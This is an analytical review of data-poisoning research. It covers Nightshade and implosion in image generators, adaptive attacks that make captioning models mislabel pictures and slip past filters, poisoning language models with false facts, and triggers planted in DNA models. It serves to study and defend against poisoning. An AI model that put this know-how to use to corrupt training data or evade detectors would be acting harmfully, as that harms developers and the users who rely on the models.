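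It is tempting to credit the pixel changes for this improvement, but they probably make the poison weaker. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, compared altered pictures with openly mislabelled ones on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In both versions, the replacement pictures came from an image generator, so both were consistent. When they gave each of 100 concepts 40 poisoned images, the model drew the poisoned concepts acceptably 81% of the time with altered pictures and 64% of the time with mislabelled ones. The disguise evidently costs some strength, and the gain over the simple attack more likely comes from the careful choice of pictures and captions. (The two papers share several authors, all at the University of Chicago.)

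The number of poisoned images needed also depends on how common the concept is. Shan and colleagues found that it grows linearly with the number of related clean images and is about 2% of that number. For a concept with 2,260 clean images, that is about 45, in line with the other results. The linear relation is consistent with the mixture rule, but the 2% ratio is not, because under that rule 2% poison should make only about 2% of the pictures wrong.

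The number of poisoned images needed is therefore not always fifty. If the 2% held for a model trained from scratch on all 213,000 pictures of Van Gogh's work, poisoning his style would take more than 4,000 images. This is a large extrapolation, and the relation may not be linear at that scale.

### Which clean images should count?

The number of poisoned images needed to change the three pretrained models seems surprisingly small at first. Stable Diffusion had already trained on up to 240,000 pictures of a typical concept, but about 200 poisoned images, less than 0.1% of that number, were enough to change what it drew.

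That may be the wrong comparison, because the poison arrived in a later update of 100,000 images, and the last stage of training can affect a model more than its share of the examples would suggest. At each training step in the update, only the update's own clean images can offset the poison.

The clean update can't contain many related pictures. If they are as common there as in the small model's data (2,260 in a million), the update contains about 226 for each concept. Then 50 poisoned images correspond to a β of 18%, and 200 to a β of 47%. An appendix to the paper gives the size of the clean update as 50,000 images instead of 100,000, which would raise these values to 31% and 64%. The observed success rates are still higher, but not so high that they are hard to explain.

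Earlier training can give a model little protection against poisoning, as an experiment on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, shows. Ding and colleagues first trained a model on the whole dataset, which has about 1,200 pictures per class. They then updated it with 50 pictures from each of 100 classes, and in ten of those classes all 50 pictures had the wrong label. After the update, the model drew the ten poisoned classes correctly 1.3% of the time and the other classes 72.4% of the time, compared with 73.5% before any poisoning. The poisoned share, β, was about 4% of all the pictures the model had ever trained on for those ten classes but 100% of those in the update, and the share in the update was the better guide to the damage.

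In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who runs the model update and can leave out clean pictures entirely. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 for 40 passes on nothing but copies of a hateful meme captioned "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog". Twenty images were enough to change what the model drew in every case, and five were enough in some. This attacker has far more power than one who can only add data, so these figures don't show that the attack is more efficient than Nightshade, although they are sometimes presented that way.

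The danger to a developer therefore depends on how much clean data arrives with the poison. Fifty altered pictures are a serious problem in an update with a few hundred clean pictures of the same concept, but an attacker would presumably need far more in an update a hundred times larger.

### Spillover to neighbouring concepts

The poison also damages other concepts, especially those close to the target. Shan and colleagues measured closeness by the distance between the concepts' vectors in CLIP's text encoder. With 100 poisoned images, the attack success rate was 85% on the target concept, 22% on concepts at a moderate distance and 5% on those far away.

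Unpoisoned models fail up to 8% of the time, so the 5% failure rate shows no measurable harm to the distant concepts. The 22% rate does indicate damage, but only the excess over the unpoisoned rate, at least 14 points, should count as spillover.

This probably happens because the diffusion model receives vectors instead of words. "Dog" and "puppy" have similar vectors, so a model that has learned to draw a cat for one will tend to draw a cat for the other. Users therefore can't reliably avoid the attack by switching to a synonym.

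Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern with the memes. The more similar a prompt was to the poisoned one, the more the images it produced resembled the meme. Adding clean examples of one similar concept to the update also protected other concepts that the update left out. For one meme, this cut the rise in FID on ordinary prompts by 82%. The effect of clean data therefore spreads to other concepts too, which may help explain why distant concepts are damaged so little by an update that contains many clean pictures of other things.

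Ding and colleagues used cross-attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that the model connects with each word in the prompt. They updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 20,000 images, 200 of them poisoned so that "bird" would produce chandeliers. With the prompt "a photo of bird", the map for "bird" traced the outline of a chandelier. In a comparison model with poisoned images for "fish", it still traced a bird. The poisoning therefore changed what the model drew for "bird" but did not remove the word's influence on the picture.

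### Training on more clean data

Further training on clean images mostly failed to repair the damage from a small poisoned update. Shan and colleagues trained a poisoned model on 200,000 more clean images, twice the size of the original update, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

This result counts against the argument that the most recent training data determines what the model draws. By the estimate used above, 200,000 images would include about 450 related to the target concept, all seen after the poison. If only order mattered, those images should have restored the concept. The result fits better with the other explanation, that the model learns a concept slowly from typical web images because they are so inconsistent, but learns the replacement quickly from the poison. On that view, the original model could draw dogs well only because it had trained on a huge number of them,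 and a few hundred more aren't enough for it to relearn the concept.

A repair set of clear, well-captioned pictures of dogs might therefore work much better than the same number of random clean images, but the developer would have to know which concept to repair.

### When the whole model collapses

The results above are for poisoning one concept at a time. Shan and colleagues also poisoned many at once, and at 250 concepts the model stopped producing sensible pictures even for prompts unrelated to any of them. Shan and colleagues had no theory of why this happens. Ding and colleagues studied the effect in detail and call it implosion.

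They updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50,000 images and used 40 poisoned images per targeted concept, fewer than in the single-concept attacks. They then generated five images for each of 1,000 common nouns, half of them from the pool of possible targets. An image counted as correct if its CLIP similarity to the prompt exceeded a fixed threshold, set so that about 90% of an unpoisoned model's images would pass. The table gives the percentage that passed.

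| Concepts poisoned | Poison as share of update | Mislabelled: poisoned concepts | Mislabelled: other concepts | Altered: poisoned concepts | Altered: other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 90.0 | – | 90.0 |
| 100 | 8% | 63.8 | 65.6 | 81.0 | 71.7 |
| 250 | 20% | 42.7 | 43.5 | 60.4 | 62.5 |
| 500 | 40% | 37.4 | 34.0 | 58.4 | 54.8 |

The unpoisoned concepts do about as badly as the poisoned ones in every row, and 9 points worse with 100 concepts and altered pictures. The selective loss is close to zero or negative, so the poison damaged the model generally rather than suppressing a class, even though the attacker used the same kind of poison. About a fifth of the unpoisoned nouns have a synonym among the possible targets, which is too few to explain a fall of 56 points.

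A model with one poisoned concept draws a good chandelier when prompted for a bird. After an implosion, the pictures have no recognizable subject, and the cross-attention maps look like scattered noise for both poisoned and unpoisoned words.

Ding and colleagues explain this with a score they call alignment difficulty, which estimates how hard a set of captioned pictures is to learn. For $N$ pictures $x_i$ with captions $y_i$, it is

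$$\text{AD} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i D(x_i, y_i) + \frac{1-\lambda}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\left|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k) - D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\right|.$$

The first term is the average distance between a picture and its own caption, so mislabelled pictures raise it. The second compares every pair of examples and is low if similar pictures have similar captions. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.8, and all the distances come from CLIP.

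They prove that, in a simplified setting, the attacker can choose the poison so that the difficulty rises with the number of poisoned concepts. They conjecture that beyond some level of difficulty, the model can no longer learn all the contradictory associations and falls back on averages of them. An average of a bird, a chandelier and a hat would not look like any recognizable object. They acknowledge that the theory can't predict this level.

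The score tracks the damage well within each kind of poison but not between the two. With 100 concepts and mislabelled pictures, the difficulty is 0.470 and 65% of all images pass. With 500 concepts and altered pictures, the difficulty is slightly lower (0.465), yet only 57% pass. This may be because CLIP represents an altered bird mostly as a bird, while the diffusion model trains on a compressed version that looks like a chandelier. If so, the score underestimates the difficulty for altered pictures.

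The experiment also increases the number of poisoned concepts and the number of poisoned images together, because each new concept adds 40 images. At 500 concepts, the 20,000 poisoned images make up two fifths of the update. An attack that put the same 20,000 images into ten concepts would show whether the number of concepts or the number of images matters.

The closest thing to such a test is an experiment on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Ding and colleagues trained models from scratch and added 3,000 mislabelled pictures to the 5,000 correct ones in each poisoned class. With eight classes poisoned, the poison was 32% of the data, but the model still drew the two remaining classes correctly 87% of the time, compared with 96% for the clean model. They conclude that so few classes are too simple to cause an implosion. But with only two classes poisoned, the other eight fell to 62%,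 below the 80% for the poisoned classes, even though poisoning fewer classes should not do more harm to the rest. Ding and colleagues attribute the swings to differences between classes, but without repeated training runs it's hard to conclude much from these numbers either way.

On ImageNet, the model seemed to implode. Accuracy on the other classes was 57% with 50 classes poisoned and 19% with 100. But the update covered only 100 classes, so poisoning all 100 left it with no correctly labelled pictures, which is hardly a realistic attack.

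The strongest evidence for implosion is that it appears in different models. After 500 concepts were poisoned with mislabelled pictures, Stable Diffusion XL drew unpoisoned concepts acceptably 47% of the time, down from 88%. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored higher, at 74%, but many of its pictures were a single block of colour. With 100 concepts poisoned, 85% of its pictures passed the CLIP test, but only 29% passed a test of visual quality. A fixed similarity threshold is apparently a poor way to evaluate a model in this state.

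Training on clean images only partly repairs an imploded model. Ding and colleagues tested this on the version poisoned with altered pictures for 500 concepts, in which 57% of images passed. The pass rate rose to 70% after training on 10,000 clean images and 73% after 30,000, still well short of 90%. They recommend going back to a copy of the model from before the attack.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether implosion is avoidable in *Awakening the Hydra*. They had eight attackers update Stable Diffusion 1.5 in turn, targeting up to 500 concepts in total. These attackers plant backdoors and run the training themselves, so the study does not replicate Nightshade, but it does include a version of Nightshade adapted to this setting. With that version, the share of ordinary prompts that produced a correct picture, as measured with CLIP, fell from 96% to 81% at 50 concepts and to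 57% at 500. Human ratings were similar.

The FID changed little. It rose from 18.7 to 22.1 at 50 concepts, then fell to 21.6 at 500, a slight improvement even though another quarter of the pictures had gone wrong. A developer who relied on it would have missed most of the collapse.

Wang and colleagues' own method kept 93% of ordinary prompts correct at 500 concepts. It ties each wrong picture to a rare trigger word and also trains on clean examples, some of which contain the trigger words, so no prompt has two conflicting meanings. Because the number of concepts was the same, this result supports the idea that implosion comes from contradictory captions. The method doesn't help somebody who wants to suppress hundreds of classes for ordinary prompts and keep the rest of the model working, because without a trigger the contradictions are unavoidable if the update also contains correct pictures.

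## Does the effect survive filtering, recaptioning and newer models?

Wrong captions can still suppress classes in newer image models, at least up to FLUX, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. Getting the poison into training is harder for an attacker, because many developers now rewrite captions automatically and a dedicated detector can identify Nightshade's altered images almost perfectly. There appears to be no published test on an image model from 2025 or 2026, and no documented case of a deployed model that lost a class to poisoning.

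### Poison made for a different model

Nightshade alters pictures to suit how one model represents images, but an attacker often doesn't know which model a developer will train. Shan and colleagues therefore made poison with each of their four models and tested it on all four, using 200 poisoned images per attack. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, measured with CLIP.

| Model used to make the poison | Small model trained from scratch | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion XL | DeepFloyd |
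|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 96 | 76 | 72 | 79 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87 | 87 | 78 | 86 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 90 | 85 | 91 | 90 |
| DeepFloyd | 87 | 81 | 80 | 90 |

The average success rate is 91% when the attacker and the developer use the same model and 83% when they use different ones. The worst mismatch still gives 72%. Poison made with Stable Diffusion XL transferred best, which Shan and colleagues attribute to that model's better image features. Prompt wording mattered even less than a model mismatch. Over 300 varied prompts per concept, such as "a blue dog" or a dog in the Amazon rainforest, gave success rates of 89–91%.

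### General filters and a dedicated detector

Shan and colleagues also tested whether a developer could find the poison before training. They made 300 poisoned images for each concept and tried to detect them with several general-purpose methods.

| Method | Poisoned images found | Clean images wrongly flagged | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove images on which a clean model has a high training loss | 47% | 10% | under 5% |
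| Remove images that match their captions poorly | 47% | 10% | under 4% |
| Flag images that would change the model in unusual ways | under 32% | 10% | not reported |
| Replace every caption with a machine-written one | – | – | under 6% |

The disguise helps against the second method, which found 89% of openly mislabelled images. Counting how often each concept appears doesn't work well either, because adding 300 images changed the frequency of most concepts by less than 30%, and about a fifth of concepts differ by more than that between two random samples of clean data.

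These tests probably understate how effective filtering can be. Removing 47% of 300 images leaves 159, and Nightshade needs only about 50 to have a large effect. If an attacker placed only 50 images, the same filter would leave about 26, and the attack might well become much weaker.

In an update with 100,000 clean images, filters with a 10% false-alarm rate would also discard 10,000 of them to remove 141 poisoned ones. Shan and colleagues argue that losing those clean images would hurt the model, since the unusual ones help it generate unusual things.

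Recaptioning defeats the openly mislabelled version of the attack, because a captioning model will correct the caption "dog" on a picture of a cat. It usually fails against Nightshade. A Nightshade picture captioned "dog" looks like a dog, so the captioning model writes "dog" again and the poison survives.

Shan and colleagues both designed the attack and chose the defences. They assumed that a developer would have access to the method for making the poison, but none of the filters they tested was trained on poisoned examples.

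*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) did use such examples, and its detector identified 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones. At that rate, a developer would expect to miss fewer than one of 300 poisoned images, compared with 159 for the loss filter. The false-alarm rate on billions of varied web images may not be exactly zero, but a developer would lose very little data even if the detector wrongly flagged one clean image in 10,000.

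*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this success to the regular structure of the alterations, which makes them stand out from ordinary image content. Less regular alterations might be harder to detect, so LightShed's figures may not hold for a successor to Nightshade.

Detection can still serve an artist who only wants to keep pictures out of training. Shan and colleagues point out that a developer who discards every Nightshade image is in effect obeying a request not to train on it. LightShed weakens this argument because it removes the alterations as well as detecting them, so a developer could clean the pictures and use them anyway. According to Nightshade's own website, as quoted by The American Genius, the tool is "unlikely to stay future proof over long periods of time".

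### Making the captioning model write the wrong caption

Machine-written captions protect against crude mislabelling, but attackers can target the models that write them. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13 image models and found captioning information for ten. Of those ten, every model released since DALL-E 3 in 2023 used machine-written captions, mostly from publicly available vision-language models.

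One attack on recaptioning alters a picture so that the captioning model misdescribes it. For example, a photograph of a statue still looks like a statue to a person, but the captioning model describes a cat. The developer then trains on a statue captioned "cat", which is ordinary dirty-label poison produced by the developer's own software. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the image model.

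Wu and colleagues present this as an advantage over Nightshade, whose poison they say is likely to have little effect on models it was not made for. They give no measurements to support this claim, and the transfer results above contradict it for the four models tested. The claim may hold better for newer models that represent images differently. (Four of the paper's six authors also worked on Nightshade.)

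They count a picture as successfully mislabelled if the caption meets three conditions:

- It names the target class (the cat).
- It does not name what the picture really shows (the statue).
- CLIP rates it as closer to a real picture of the target class than to the original, unaltered picture.

By this standard, the attack succeeded against three public captioning models 71–73% of the time on one large image collection and 89–93% on another. Wu and colleagues suggest that the second collection was easier because its pictures contain more detail to hide the changes.

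They then trained image models on the results. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX, they updated an existing model with 12,500 captioned pictures. The poison targeted 25 classes with 125 pictures each, so it made up a quarter of the pictures. After training, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to draw the target classes 95% of the time, Stable Diffusion XL 94% and FLUX 99%. An unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed about 9% of the time.

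The contamination share β must also have been high, although the paper does not report it. The targets came from the 100 most common subjects in each collection, and Wu and colleagues assigned each picture a single subject. A target class can therefore make up at most 1% of the clean pictures on average, or about 94 in the update if those pictures were a random sample, which puts β at 57% or more. FLUX is evidently vulnerable when most examples of a class are wrong, but this experiment doesn't show that a handful of bad pictures could damage it in a normal update.

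Smaller amounts of poison also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Poisoned pictures per class | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 9% | 58% | 82% | 87% | 89% | 95% |

These numbers support the suspicion that Nightshade's filter tests used too much poison to be informative. Halving the poison from 100 pictures to 50 lowers the success rate by 7 points, while halving it from 50 to 25 lowers it by 24 points. The table also includes only pictures that had already fooled the captioning model, so at a mislabelling rate of 72%, an attacker would need to plant about 174 altered pictures to get 125 wrong captions.

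It is unclear how selective the damage was. Wu and colleagues report failure rates only for the 25 poisoned classes, so nobody can calculate the selective loss. In the implosion experiments by Ding and colleagues, a smaller share of poison badly damaged untargeted concepts, although it was spread over more targets. But Wu and colleagues found that their poisoned models often drew the replacement class clearly, which suggests that the models had not collapsed completely.

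The paper also tests a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model trained from scratch on about 500,000 pictures, with 500 poisoned pictures for each of 25 classes, together 2.5% of the data. The model failed on the target classes 97% of the time. The paper gives no failure rate for a clean model trained on the same small dataset, and such a model might also draw some classes badly.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues repeated the updates with unaltered pictures and deliberately wrong captions. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the altered pictures had a higher success rate in all six combinations of dataset and captioning model, by about 6 percentage points on average. Wu and colleagues think the alterations increase the training loss, so each picture changes the model more. The success rates were nearly equal on Stable Diffusion XL (94% with altered pictures, 93% with unaltered ones) and on FLUX (99% and 100%),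 so the wrong caption probably causes most of the effect.

### Stopping the captioning attack

The simplest defence is to degrade each picture slightly before captioning it, then train on the original picture with the new caption. Wu and colleagues tested three ways of degrading the pictures on the four pairs of classes that were easiest to attack. They also built an adaptive attack designed with these defences in mind.

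| Change before captioning | Basic attack: mislabelled | Basic attack: success on image model | Adaptive attack: mislabelled | Adaptive attack: success on image model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% | 89% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 9% | 42% | 76% |
| Added noise | 26% | 58% | 63% | 86% |

Compression completely defeated the basic attack but barely weakened the adaptive one. Filtering out the pictures that matched their captions worst removed all of the basic attack's poison, along with 5% of the clean data, but only 6% of the adaptive attack's poison.

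In the adaptive tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the defence. A developer who keeps the choice of filter secret, or changes it from time to time, would be harder to beat. Wu and colleagues partly address this with another version of the attack, made without access to the captioning model, and the filter removed only 13% of that poison. However, they made it using eight versions of CLIP, including OpenAI's four standard ones, and the filter also relies on CLIP, so a filter based on an unrelated model would have been a harder test.

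Using several captioning models helps somewhat. When a developer generated three captions and chose one partly at random, the adaptive attack mislabelled 38% of its pictures and the image model failed 60% of the time. The failure rate rose to 84% when the developer always chose the caption that CLIP rated highest, because the attack had been designed to score well with CLIP.

The strongest defence was purification, in which a diffusion model redraws each picture to remove alterations before captioning. It cut the adaptive attack's mislabelling rate to 1.7%, but it blurred so much detail that the captions got worse, and more than a quarter of the dataset fell below a common quality threshold. Purifying 50,000 images took over 26 days on one older graphics processor.

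This drawback may not last. The purification model was several years old, and in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary image-editing models can now remove protective alterations while keeping the pictures useful. They tested six protection schemes, and larger, more advanced models generally did better. In a user study on Mist, a tool that protects artists' styles, their approach also beat LightShed, whose paper shares an author with theirs. The six schemes did not include Nightshade or the captioning attack, so the result is only suggestive for those two. Processing billions of images would still be expensive, but developers already run a large captioning model on every picture.

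Attacking a commercial captioning service is harder because the attacker cannot inspect the model. The basic attack almost never worked on a captioning model it was not made for. The improved version made Microsoft's service mislabel 42% of pictures and Google's 45%. Wu and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on pictures that had fooled each service, and the model failed to draw the target classes 82% and 73% of the time, respectively. The paper's abstract reports over 73% success against these services, which refers to the image model's failures after training, not to the services' captioning errors. Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact.

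### Training that resists the poison

Developers can also change how a model learns from altered images. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, retrained the network that compresses images for Stable Diffusion so that small changes to an image would have little effect on the compressed version. They then updated a diffusion model with 10,000 images, some of them poisoned with Nightshade. The model with the standard compression network was easy to attack even at low poisoning rates, while the model with the retrained network resisted, even when the alterations were large enough to be clearly visible. The defence would also need to hold against poison designed for the retrained network.

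This is the closest study to an independent replication of Nightshade, since none of the researchers worked on the original. It supports the claim that the attack works, but it is less useful for estimating how well, because the update was a tenth of the size Shan and colleagues used and the alterations were subject to a different limit. It also counted an image as a failure if its CLIP similarity to the prompt was below 0.25, and the implosion experiments showed how misleading a fixed threshold can be.

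*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem, poison that prevents a model from learning a new object. Textual inversion teaches an existing model a new object from a few photographs by learning a vector for one new word and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a standard collection of 101 objects and other subjects. When the photographs were clean, the generated images had an average similarity of 0.46 to the real object, measured with an image-recognition network called DINOv2.

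Six kinds of poison reduced the average to 0.21, and the three strongest reduced it to 0.10. One of these works much like Nightshade, but the test did not include Nightshade itself.

The poison mostly affected training steps with little noise and drew learning away from the object towards the rest of the picture. The defence therefore compresses the photographs, trains only at higher noise levels and ignores errors outside the area around the object. Similarity returned to 0.46 with all three changes and reached 0.37 with compression alone.

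The model could therefore still learn from the same poisoned photographs what it had lost access to. However, the defence may be difficult to apply when training a whole image model. Textual inversion can skip the low-noise steps because the existing model can already draw fine detail, which a model trained from scratch still has to learn. The developer also has to know which object matters in each picture, but a developer guarding against an unknown attack does not know which class is the target.

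### Evidence from deployed models

Shan and colleagues report that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the first five days after its release. The download count is little evidence of whether the poison reached any model, because it does not show how many altered pictures people posted, how many of those pictures developers collected, or how many survived filtering.

Even a large number of poisoned pictures might not produce a successful attack. In the experiments, all the poisoned pictures for a given concept pushed the model towards the same replacement. Artists who act separately may protect different subjects and choose different replacements, so their pictures could partly cancel each other out. Shan and colleagues suggest that owners of similar content could coordinate.

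Some people also report that Nightshade does not work. A hobbyist article on Hugging Face, *Glaze and the Effectiveness of Anti-AI Methods for Diffusion Models*, claims that Nightshade images do no harm when used to fine-tune a model with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. The article gives no data, and the Nightshade experiments did not test LoRA, so the article is weak evidence either way.

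The lack of a documented case is evidence that poison has not yet destroyed common classes in popular models, because users would quickly notice if a widely used image generator drew cats for every dog prompt. It is much weaker evidence for a rare class or a minor artist's style, because few people would ask for it, and those who did might assume the model had never learned it.

Outsiders also lack the means to confirm a suspected case. They would need the training data to find the poison, and an otherwise identical model trained without it to show that the poison caused the failure. Companies rarely release either. *Stability AI defendants oppose Andersen's attempt to reverse ruling* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that, in a lawsuit by artists against Stability AI and other companies, a magistrate judge barred the artists' expert Ben Zhao, one of Nightshade's creators, from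 seeing the companies' confidential datasets. The judge reasoned that Zhao was in effect a competitor because his tools make the companies' models less reliable. The artists asked for the ruling to be reversed, and Stability AI opposed the request in August 2025.

Developers could look for poison, but they have little reason to publish what they find. A company that discovered a damaged class during testing could return to an earlier version, remove the suspect data and release the repaired model without telling anyone. Outsiders therefore can't use public evidence to distinguish attacks that failed from attacks that developers quietly stopped or attacks that caused small losses nobody has noticed.

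## How does the effect change with the poisoning rate?

Suppression usually increases with the poisoning rate, but that rate can be measured as a share of the whole dataset or of the target class. The same 300 mislabelled pictures can be 0.03% of a dataset and 60% of a class. The first figure suggests that a larger dataset gives more protection only if the attacker's share shrinks, while the second suggests that only correct pictures of the target class help.

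### Three ways to state a dose

Experimenters report the amount of poisoning as a dataset-wide rate, a contamination share (β) or a number of poisoned examples. Suppose a dataset has a million captioned pictures, 200 of which show otterhounds, a rare breed of dog. An attacker adds 300 pictures of cats captioned "otterhound". The dataset-wide rate is 0.03%, but β, the poisoned share of pictures with that caption, is 60%. If the attacker instead captions the cats "dog", and the dataset already has 100,000 pictures with that caption, the dataset-wide rate is the same but β is only 0.3%.

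For added poison, the two shares are related by

$$\beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \pi(1-\varepsilon)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the dataset-wide rate and $\pi$ is the target class's share of the clean data. If a class makes up 0.1% of the data, a rate of 0.01% already gives a β of about 9%.

Koilakos and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on 50,000 stretches of DNA, of which 17,196 overlapped binding sites for the protein CTCF. Poisoning a tenth of these CTCF stretches meant poisoning 1,720, or 3.44% of the full dataset.

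### Proportional, S-shaped and saturating curves

A dose–response curve could be a straight line, with suppression proportional to the dose. It could be S-shaped, with almost no effect below some threshold and a steep rise above it. Or it could saturate, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. Pharmacologists often fit such data with the Hill equation, which can produce all of these shapes:

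$$S(m) = S_{\max}\,\frac{m^h}{m^h + m_{50}^h}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of poisoned examples, $S_{\max}$ is the maximum suppression, $m_{50}$ is the number of poisoned examples that produces half of $S_{\max}$, and $h$ sets the steepness of the curve. The formula reduces to the earlier mixture rule when $h = 1$, $S_{\max} = 1$ and $m_{50}$ equals the number of correct examples.

Under the mixture rule, suppression follows a straight line when plotted against the poisoned fraction β, a saturating curve when plotted against the number of poisoned examples, and an S-shaped curve when that number is on a logarithmic axis. An S-shaped curve is therefore not enough to show a threshold. The curve has to be steeper than one with a Hill coefficient of $h = 1$, for which 90% suppression takes 81 times as many poisoned examples as 10% suppression. With $h = 4$, it takes three times as many.

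The best evidence for proportionality in image models is the experiment on randomly mislabelled digits, where the share of wrong digits closely followed β. Something similar happens with facts in language models. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, further trained four Qwen2.5 models on true and false statements about 52 subjects, such as whether Paris or Marseille is the capital of France. With 10% false statements, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. With 50% the figure was 27–33%, and with 90% or more it was over 55%. (The abstract gives over 55% for the 50% dose too, which does not match the detailed results.)

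Excluding the roughly 30% of answers that matched neither option, about 10%, 43% and 80–90% were false, which is close to the mixture rule. But a smooth average over many facts can hide sudden changes in individual ones. Churina and colleagues found that preferences tended to flip abruptly between checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) after long periods with little change.

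The clearest S-shaped curve comes from the fine-tuning experiment on Evo 2. The poison was a fixed 19-letter CTCF motif followed by 1,000 adenines. Koilakos and colleagues counted how often the fine-tuned model continued a sequence with only adenines, both after the exact motif and after natural CTCF sites that differed from it by up to five letters.

| CTCF stretches poisoned | Only adenine after exact motif | Only adenine after natural near-match |
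|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | about 0% |
| 5% | 11.8% | about 0% |
| 10% | 76.0% | about 0% |
| 15% | 88.0% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 91.4% | 5.2% |
| 40% | 95.6% | 18.8% |
| 60% | 97.2% | 21.4% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 32.0% |

Between poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the steepness $h$ for the exact motif is between 4 and 5, far above the mixture rule's value of 1. The natural sites are a better test of class suppression because they don't require inserting anything into the prompt. At these sites, the effect rises much more gradually and reaches only 32% even when no clean CTCF stretch is left in the training data. The steep curve may therefore be typical of exact triggers but not of whole classes.

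The captioning attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed saturation, with the failure rate rising much faster up to 50 poisoned pictures per class than beyond that. The experiment included no dose between 0 and 25 pictures per class, so this could easily be the top of an S-shaped curve. The "phase transition" that Pan and colleagues described is also based on too few doses.

The way an experimenter scores the output can also create a threshold. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained language models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Two small Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases after training on 500 false statements per country, but always preferred the false one after training on 1,000.

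In the smaller model, the lower dose removed nearly all of the true capital's average advantage, even though the 15 cases at that dose look like complete failures of the attack when scored as right or wrong. The advantage fell from 18.4 to 0.15 units of log probability per token, which in terms of probability is a drop from a factor of about 100 million to a factor of 1.16.

### Poisoned motifs in DNA models

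Koilakos and colleagues also poisoned two DNA models during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The models were a 100-million-parameter version of Evo 2 and an 800-million-parameter GENERator model. They inserted a motif at a random position in real stretches of DNA and overwrote the next 1,000 to 2,000 letters with a fixed false sequence. The false sequence was all adenine after the TATA box and the CTCF motif, and a short repeating pattern after the nullomer.

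They then gave each model 50 stretches of real DNA ending in the motif and counted how often it produced the false sequence, which they call activation. The doses below are cumulative, meaning that each is the poisoned share of everything the model had trained on so far.

| Model | Motif | Dose for 80% activation | Near saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | CTCF | about 0.6% | 100% at 0.69% |
| Evo 2 | TATA box | just above 0.63% | over 92% from 0.76% |
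| Evo 2 | Nullomer | about 0.69% | over 95% by 1% |
| GENERator | CTCF | about 0.55% | over 95% from 0.85% |
| GENERator | Nullomer | about 0.80% | over 95% by 1% |
| GENERator | TATA box | never | no effect up to 2% |

No motif had a detectable effect at poisoning rates below about 0.35%. With 50 prompts, zero activations are consistent with a true activation rate of up to about 6%, so a weak effect could have gone unnoticed.

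These doses are shares of the whole dataset, but the training data contained almost no correct examples to counteract the poison. The exact CTCF motif occurred three times in Evo 2's clean training data, the TATA-box motif 17 times and the nullomer never. For GENERator, the researchers removed the few natural occurrences. β was therefore close to 100% almost from the start. The experiment measures how much poison a model needs to learn a new association, which may be quite different from the amount needed to displace an old one.

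The poison failed for the TATA box in GENERator, where it did have to compete with other training data. GENERator uses six-letter tokens, and it splits the TATA-box motif into ACGCCT followed by ATATAT. ATATAT is the third most common token in the training data, with about 31 million occurrences, but the attacker supplied only about 27,000 examples in which adenine followed it. After training, the median probability of the first false token was 0.2%, compared with over 99% for the other two motifs.

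Koilakos and colleagues explain this by the ratio of poisoned examples to natural occurrences of the motif's last token. The ratio was 0.00087 for the TATA box, 0.0045 for CTCF and 0.0039 for the nullomer. They also replaced each token in turn in the input to a clean model, and changing ATATAT shifted the prediction 2.8 times as much as changing ACGCCT. A model that relies mostly on ATATAT has to learn a rule that millions of ordinary examples contradict.

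The explanation is plausible, but it is based on one failure among three motifs, which also differ in length (two tokens for the TATA box, three for CTCF and four for the nullomer). Testing a longer motif that ends in ATATAT would show whether the common last token is the obstacle. Using about five times as much poison would also test this, by raising the TATA box's ratio to match CTCF's.

### Dose or training time?

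A more basic problem with the pretraining thresholds is that Koilakos and colleagues trained one model per motif instead of a separate model for each dose. They added poison at an increasing rate during training and read the curve from successive checkpoints.

In Evo 2, the number of poisoned examples after a fraction $f$ of training is $Nf^2$, where $N$ is the final number. If the whole run contains $T$ examples, the cumulative dose is

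$$\frac{Nf^2}{Tf} = \frac{N}{T}\,f,$$

which is exactly proportional to training time. The model at 0.7% had trained twice as long as the model at 0.35% and had received four times as many poisoned examples. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, had also fallen. Any of these could explain the rise in activation. The cumulative dose even understates the current one, since at 0.35% overall, the poison made up 0.7% of the examples arriving at that moment.

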